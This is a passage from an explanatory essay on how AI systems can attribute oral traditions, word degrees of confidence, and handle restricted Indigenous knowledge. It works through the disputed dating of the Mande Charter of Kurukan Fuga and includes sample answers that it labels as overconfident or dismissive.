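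If a system fails these consistency tests, at least one of the probabilities it assigns must be wrong, but a system can pass and still be inaccurate. For example, it could consistently give every tradition a 5% chance of being true. Testers could run these tests today on thousands of traditions, including those whose truth nobody will ever establish.

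## Naming oral sources and wording an answer

A system can reach a sensible credence for the village's flood and still mislead the user, who sees only its answer. The answer has to show where the story comes from and how far to believe it.

### What a full attribution contains

A full attribution has six parts:

| Part | In the flood story | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Teller | An elder | His neighbours may have told it differently |
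| Community | The village that claimed the old riverbank | It had something to gain |
| Recorder | A district officer, through an interpreter | He chose the question and what to write down |
| Date | 1930 | Nothing written later can have influenced it |
| Language | The village's own, then English | "The water ate the houses" may be a stock phrase |
| Publication | A 1968 book that quotes the report | A reader can check the wording |

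The officer never wrote down the elder's name. The answer should mention this ("an elder whom the officer did not name"), because a reader may otherwise assume the name can be looked up.

Few answers have room for all six parts, but "An elder told a district officer in 1930" is short enough for almost any answer. It includes much of what affects how confident the AI should be in the story: one teller, an official listener and a gap of eighty years. A user who wants to check the story can ask for the rest.

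Academic citation styles have often had no place for such details. *More Than Personal Communication* (MacLeod, 2021) describes templates for citing Indigenous elders and knowledge keepers, which NorQuest College in Canada published in 2018. MacLeod, a librarian from the James Smith Cree Nation, had found that the standard guides treated an unrecorded teaching as a personal communication, like a phone call. It got a short mention in the text but, unlike a tweet, no entry in the reference list. By 2021, 25 institutions in Canada and the United States had adopted the templates or linked to them.

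A sample entry gives Delores Cardinal's name, her nation (Goodfish Lake Cree), the treaty territory, the city where she lives, the words "Oral teaching" and the date. Naming the nation stops readers from treating one people's teaching as the view of all Indigenous people. The entry can also include how the teaching came down through a family, for instance that the teller heard it from a grandmother. Kwantlen Polytechnic University's *Elder & Knowledge Keeper citation* adds the territory where the person shared the teaching, and puts an elder's wishes above the citation style.

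MacLeod designed the templates for a writer who heard the teaching in person, so they have no separate place for a recorder, an interpreter or a publication. A language model has only read about the teaching, so its citations need all three. A fuller citation makes a teaching easier to trace and credits its teller, but it doesn't make the teaching more likely to be true.

For *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), Zhao, Cha and colleagues held four workshops with 22 public school educators on O'ahu, Hawai'i, about tools for checking AI output. One participant had noticed ChatGPT mixing up two traditional stories about Maui, one about finding the islands and one about the sun. Another said that anyone judging a source should ask "who was their kumu?" (teacher), and then who taught that teacher. The group sketched a tool that would show this line of teachers, much as an isnad lists the transmitters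 of a hadith.

The participants explained that practitioners interpret the same proverb or story differently, so there is often no single correct version to check an answer against. A reader who knows the line of teachers knows whose version it is. Asking for that line would also have exposed the muddled Maui story, since ChatGPT could not have named a teacher who told it that way.

### Wikipedia's experiment with oral citations

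In 2011 Achal Prabhala, an adviser to the foundation that hosts Wikipedia, tried citing speakers directly. According to the Centre for Internet and Society's *People are Knowledge*, the project was meant to help with the lack of published material in some languages. For example, 40 million people in the Indian state of Kerala had played the game dabba kali as children, but its Wikipedia article cited no sources. Prabhala's team recorded villagers in India and South Africa describing games and a home-made drink, put the recordings online and cited them in articles.

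Written sources can lose their authors too. Noam Cohen reported on the project for the New York Times, and Krishna (2011) reposted the report as *When Knowledge Isn't Written, Does It Still Count?*. The copy has Krishna's name under the headline and Cohen's only at the end, so a program that relied on the byline would credit the wrong person.

Many editors objected to the recordings. Ford, in *Ethnographies of the Digitally Dispossessed*, describes the dispute over an article on surr, a team game from northern India. The article cited interviews with two public servants who had played the game. One editor dismissed an interviewee as "simply a layperson". Another, the historian Ziko van Dijk, argued that scholars have to compare several accounts because memory is unreliable and what one person describes may not be true elsewhere. Ting Chen, who had chaired the foundation's board, replied that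 scholars can't pay attention to everything.

Wikipedia's verifiability rule requires that readers be able to check statements against a reliable source, which in practice means a published one. In a discussion under The Signpost's *Recent research* (2013), one editor thought that oral citations broke this rule. Another saw little difference between writing observations down and speaking them into a microphone. The second editor has the better case if the purpose is checking, because anyone who understands the language can listen to a recording, whereas nobody can check the district officer's three lines against what the elder said.

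Wikipedia's ban on original research is a stronger objection, since an editor who chooses whom to interview is doing fieldwork. Van Dijk was also right that two players cannot establish how everyone in northern India played surr. Attributing the description to "two men who played surr as boys", if that is who they were, would meet much of his objection, because the recordings support that narrower claim. The complaint about laypeople is weaker, because somebody who played a children's game is a good authority on how he played it.

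Opponents removed the links to the recordings. When Ford studied the article, its only linked source was a newspaper story, so readers could no longer hear the players.

More recent projects have tried to make recordings easier to check. OpenSpeaks Archives (2026), which documents languages with few written resources, published a framework in March that calls for a documented origin, community review and subtitles in several languages. For a recording in Rongpo, a language with about 7,500 speakers in India, a native speaker of the related variety Marcha reviewed the subtitles with her mother. Such a review can catch translation errors, but not errors in the speaker's memory. The subtitles have time codes, so an AI system could cite the minute when a speaker made a claim.

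### Words for a source and words for confidence

In *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025) borrow a distinction from linguistics between evidence (how a speaker knows something) and commitment (how sure the speaker is). "An elder told an officer" expresses evidence and "probably" expresses commitment, but some common phrases express both.

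The sentence "Legend says that a flood drove the village uphill" doesn't identify who tells the story. Many readers will take "legend" to mean that the story is false, so the wording lowers their confidence without giving them a reason. "Legend says" is fair when the tellers themselves treat the story as a legend.

The phrase "the Haudenosaunee hold that" attributes a present belief to a whole people. It suits something many of them have said recently, such as that the Peacemaker brought the law of peace, but not one teller's remark about an eclipse that other Haudenosaunee accounts leave out.

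"Historians infer" suggests that several specialists reasoned from indirect evidence to a conclusion, as scientists did when they dated the Cascadia earthquake from dead trees and Japanese records. The phrase is inaccurate when one historian has only reprinted three lines written by an officer.

The choice of verb can also be unfair. If an AI system writes that the archive "records" a flood but the elders "claim" there was one, readers will trust the archive more before they have seen any evidence. To apply equal scrutiny, the system should use the same verb for both sources unless it explains why the verbs differ.

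Some languages mark the source of a statement in their grammar. A Turkish speaker who says *geldi* ("he came") presents the arrival as something witnessed, while *gelmiş* means the speaker heard about or inferred it. Quechua has separate endings for direct knowledge, hearsay and conjecture. Linguists disagree about whether such markers also express doubt, so a translator who turns a hearsay ending into "supposedly" may add scepticism the speaker did not intend.

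French can use the conditional for hearsay. Diallo Faleme, in *La charte de Kurukan Fuga*, writes that the contents of a West African charter "remonterait" to the reign of Sundiata, Mali's founder. The conditional ending means that they reportedly go back that far. A model that translates the verb as "goes back" presents a report as a fact.

### Whether models choose the right words

Li and colleagues tested eight open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families on simple stories. In one, somebody hides a toy in one of three boxes. If the story rules out two boxes, the toy must be in the third, and if it rules out only one, the toy may be in either of the other two. The models had to choose between words like "must" and "may".

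The best model chose correctly 95% of the time and the worst 51%, about the same as guessing. The worst got both stories in a pair right only 2.4% of the time. Together, these figures mean it gave the same answer to both stories in nearly 98% of pairs, whatever the evidence. All the models did worse when the answer was "may" than when it was "must". This is a problem for oral tradition, where the evidence usually leaves several possibilities open.

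In a second test, the models had to choose between "know", "believe" and "doubt". Accuracy ranged from 36% to 73%, and the models did much better on statements of fact than on statements about what somebody believed. Six of the eight models never got all eight statements about a story right. These models date from 2024, and the strongest current ones would probably do far better on stories about toys and boxes. Choosing the right word for a disputed tradition is harder, because the model also has to judge the evidence.

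A model can also hedge too much. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) distinguishes hesitation that reflects a real limit of knowledge from hesitation that is only performed. Markers of performed hesitation were about twice as dense in model-written text as in text by human experts or non-experts. For example, "The village may have moved in about 1850, possibly after a flood" casts as much doubt on the move as on its date and cause, even if maps prove the move. A better version would be "The village moved uphill in the nineteenth century. The only known account gives a flood as the cause, and it comes from an elder whose village was claiming the old riverbank." The reader can then see which part is doubtful and why.

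### How readers take an answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much people trust such wording. The researchers showed 301 Americans questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right, but could not see the probability that the model had assigned to it. The researchers then compared the two.

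People who read the models' usual explanations generally thought the answers were more accurate than they were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, participants were more confident in the right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

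The researchers then varied the wording and length of the answers. People trusted an answer most when it began "I am sure", less when it began "I am somewhat sure", and least when it began "I am not sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A long, vivid account of the flood could therefore seem more reliable than the one-sentence report behind it.

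When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate. The researchers found this by selecting the matching cases from their data and did not test it on new participants. The participants' own answers to multiple-choice questions did not improve, because knowing that a model is unsure doesn't tell anyone the right answer. The questions all had known answers, so the experiment shows how people respond to hedges but not which hedge to use for a disputed tradition.

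The prompts in this experiment put the doubt at the start of each explanation. If an AI system leaves it until a final paragraph, it may not have the same effect.

### Restricted knowledge

Some communities have rules about who may hear or repeat a story. SFU Library's *Citing Indigenous Elders & Knowledge Keepers* suggests noting in the citation any teachings that people share only at certain times of year or with specific people. MacLeod advises writers to discuss seasonal restrictions with the knowledge keeper, because people may read a publication at any time. People may also read an AI system's answer at any time.

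The best-known general standard is the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. According to *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026), the principles support a community's right to govern how others collect and use data about its land, culture and knowledge. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station, refused companies' offers to buy its recordings and wrote its own licence for Māori language data. Inuit partners in the IKTRACE project also wanted contributors, such as an elder who develops a new term, to receive proper credit.

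Traditional Knowledge labels can show whether a particular song is restricted, which CARE doesn't do. The organisation Local Contexts developed these digital tags with Indigenous communities, who attach them to recordings and texts. Communities can use the labels to request attribution, mark a story as belonging to one season, or mark material as restricted to women. But a website that copies the text may leave out the label, so a system with a search tool should look for the original archive's entry. It should not assume that material is restricted because it contains words like "sacred", or it will withhold stories that communities have published for everyone.

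Vaughan and Woolagoodja describe in *AI has powerful uses for First Nations oral cultural knowledge* how they gathered the records of Sam Woolagoodja, a Wororra lawman in north-western Australia who worked with researchers for over 40 years. They used Claude to read old handwriting and compare genealogies, and found it most useful when they limited it to sources they trusted. They warn that general-purpose AI has no concept of knowledge restricted by gender, age or ceremonial authority. They are developing a closed system that the community would govern and that younger people living in town could consult.

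Participants in the Hawaiian workshops also favoured local control. Some teachers in the Hawaiian-language programme feared putting their materials online because hostile outsiders might misuse them. But the participants did not agree on who should be in charge, so a developer who asks "the community" for permission may get several answers. One group preferred state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third suggested leaving it to each school.

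### When withholding is honest

Suppose an archive marks the old woman's song about the flood as restricted to women of the village, and a user asks for the words. An AI system can honestly decline to repeat them, but it would be dishonest to say that no song exists or to describe the other sources as if they were the only ones.

When the system leaves out a restricted source, it should say something like "There is also a song about the flood, but the archive restricts it to women of the village, so I have left it out." Otherwise the user may treat the gap as evidence that nobody remembered the flood. The notice also tells the user whom to ask, and lets people object if the restriction is out of date or somebody made it up.

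In some communities, even the existence of a song may be secret. The system could add a general notice whenever it discusses that community's ceremonies: "Some knowledge on this subject is restricted and not included here." The notice is true, and because it appears every time, it doesn't reveal which questions touch on a secret.

Restricted evidence also makes it harder to report a credence. Suppose the public sources justify 40% and the song would raise this to 60%. Reporting 60% would give the user a figure that the public sources don't justify and hint at what the song contains, while reporting 40% without qualification would misstate the system's own credence. The system can honestly say "On the published evidence alone, about 40%" because this wording specifies which evidence the figure is based on.

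Withholding the words achieves less once an anthropologist has published them, but it still limits their spread. A system that repeats them to anyone who asks spreads them much further than a rare book does, and usually without the book's explanation of the rules. The case for withholding is weakest when the user has an important decision to make, such as whether to defend a land claim. The system should then be especially clear that it has left something out, so that the user can seek access through the community.

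### The Mande Charter "of 1236"

Users may well ask about the Mande Charter as if its date were settled. ADF Magazine's *Les règles de la charte du Manden résonnent aujourd'hui* (2019) describes it as one of the first constitutions in human history, composed by Sundiata and a group of wise men in about 1235. It adds that historians know of only one older constitution or bill of rights, Magna Carta. Griots, the region's hereditary keepers of tradition, are said to have passed the charter down orally.

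In the epic of Sundiata (also spelled Sunjata), the hero defeats the king of Sosso and then holds an assembly at Kurukan Fuga, in what is now Mali, to organise his empire. The Guinean historian Djibril Tamsir Niane published a griot's version in 1960 that includes this "division of the world". Other versions are harder to consult. Every seven years, the griots of Kéla, in Mali, perform what people call the official version in a sanctuary, and they take care that nobody else can reproduce it.

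The best-known list of laws is much more recent. According to the title page of Radio Rurale de Guinée's *La Charte de Kurukan Fuga* (1998), it came from a workshop for griots and rural radio staff in Kankan, Guinea, from March 2 to 12, 1998. Griots from many places left aside the epic's battles and recited what they knew of Sundiata as a lawgiver, producing a text of 44 articles. Kouyaté writes in *The Charter of Kurukan Fuga* that Guinean linguists helped transcribe and translate the Malinke text under his supervision. The radio edition's own foreword notes that specialists want oral tradition treated with caution.

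Further workshops followed in 1999 and 2002. A project document from CELHTO, an African research centre for oral tradition, then proposed a meeting in Bamako in 2004 to "validate" the Kankan version and choose the best form for publishing it. Participants at such a meeting can choose which text to publish, but they can't show that it is old by agreeing on it. A griot's recitation of the 44 articles today may also come from the published version.

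The ethnologist Youssouf Tata Cissé collected a second text, the Hunters' Oath, with the traditionist Wa Kamissoko. People call both texts the Mande Charter, and Diallo Faleme lists *Manden Kalikan*, "the oath of Mande", as another title for the charter of Kurukan Fuga. The confusion matters because the oath rejects slavery, whereas the Kankan text tells masters to give their slaves a day of rest each week.

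In 2009 UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, added the charter to its list of intangible cultural heritage and described it as one of the world's oldest constitutions. The list recognises traditions that communities value and practise today. Historians don't have to confirm a tradition's age for it to be listed.

### Who disputes its age

Nofi (2025) reports that the anthropologist Jean-Loup Amselle and the historian Francis Simonis consider the charter a modern reconstruction, motivated by a wish to give Africa an ancestral version of human rights. Simonis dates its creation to the Kankan workshop. Amselle calls the date of 1236 a total invention, but he thinks the contents probably come from earlier inquiries among elders and griots by Souleymane Kanté, the Guinean scholar who invented the N'Ko alphabet. Kanté died in 1987, so if Amselle is right, part of the charter is at least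 a decade older than the workshop, though about seven centuries younger than Sundiata.

The motive is a reason to check the charter carefully, but people with a political aim can also publish something old. The workshop's date is better evidence, because nobody has produced an early recording of the same list.

Other arguments against the charter are weaker. The Présidence du Mali's *Les textes constitutionnels antérieurs* reports critics who say that nobody in Mande could read or write at the time, and that the Mandinka language has no words for "article" or "chapter". The first point proves little, because people can hand down laws without writing. The second suggests that somebody added the legal format later, but the rules themselves could be older.

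Some rules probably describe old customs. But people often credit a founder with the arrangements they live under, as the people of Gonja did with Ndewura Jakpa's sons, so a custom may be old without coming from Sundiata.

### Three answers about the charter

Suppose a user asks, "What was the Mande Charter of 1236?" An overconfident answer would be:

> The Mande Charter of 1236 was one of the world's first constitutions. Its 44 articles abolished slavery and guaranteed human rights, and griots have preserved them word for word ever since.

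This gives the thirteenth century a list from 1998 and mixes in the Hunters' Oath. A dismissive answer would be just as sure of itself:

> The Mande Charter is a modern myth. Activists invented it in 1998 to give Africa its own Magna Carta.

It ignores the 1960 version of the assembly, treats a suspected motive as proof and leaves out the griots. A better answer keeps apart the four claims about the story, its age, the event and the details:

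> Griots in Guinea and Mali say that Sundiata, the founder of the Mali Empire, held an assembly at Kurukan Fuga and gave his people laws. A version of that story was in print by 1960. The best-known text, with 44 articles, comes from a workshop of griots and radio staff at Kankan, Guinea, in March 1998. Some of its rules may be much older, but nobody has shown that the list dates from the thirteenth century, and scholars such as Jean-Loup Amselle and Francis Simonis consider it a modern reconstruction. No reliable source supports the date 1236. UNESCO listed the charter as living heritage in 2009, which reflects its importance today but does not settle its age.

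The wording "Griots in Guinea and Mali say that" identifies the people who keep the story. "Legend says" would leave out those people, and "Malians believe" would attribute a belief to many people who have never expressed a view.

The phrase "Sundiata, the founder of the Mali Empire" needs no hedge, because Ibn Khaldun also wrote about him in the fourteenth century. The answer attributes the assembly and the laws to the griots. A reasonable probability that some such assembly took place might be 50%, since a great victory needed a settlement but tellers also had reason to invent one.

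The sentence "A version of that story was in print by 1960" keeps the reader from concluding that the Kankan workshop invented the assembly, without stating that the assembly happened.

**"The best-known text ... comes from a workshop"** names the recorders, place and date. "Comes from" is deliberately neutral, because the griots may have recited old rules, composed new ones or done both. Giving only the month avoids a small conflict over the date, since Kouyaté says the workshop began on March 3.

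"Some of its rules may be much older" uses "may" because the evidence leaves that possibility open. "Nobody has shown" describes the state of research and fits a credence below 5% that the whole list dates from Sundiata's reign. Naming Amselle and Simonis lets the user look up their arguments, while "historians agree" would overstate the support for them.

The sentence "The year 1236 has no reliable source" is blunt because the user's question took the date for granted. Griots don't count years from the birth of Christ, so somebody must have calculated the year or made it up.

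**"UNESCO listed the charter as living heritage"** is included because the user will probably come across the listing and may take it as proof. The rest of the sentence explains what the listing means.

The answer leaves out slavery, because the user did not ask about it and a fair account would have to introduce the Hunters' Oath. It is still over 100 words long, and people tend to trust long answers more than they should. If the user wants only one sentence, the system could write: "Griots say that Sundiata gave Mali its laws at Kurukan Fuga, but the text known as the Mande Charter dates from a 1998 workshop, and scholars dispute how much of it is older."
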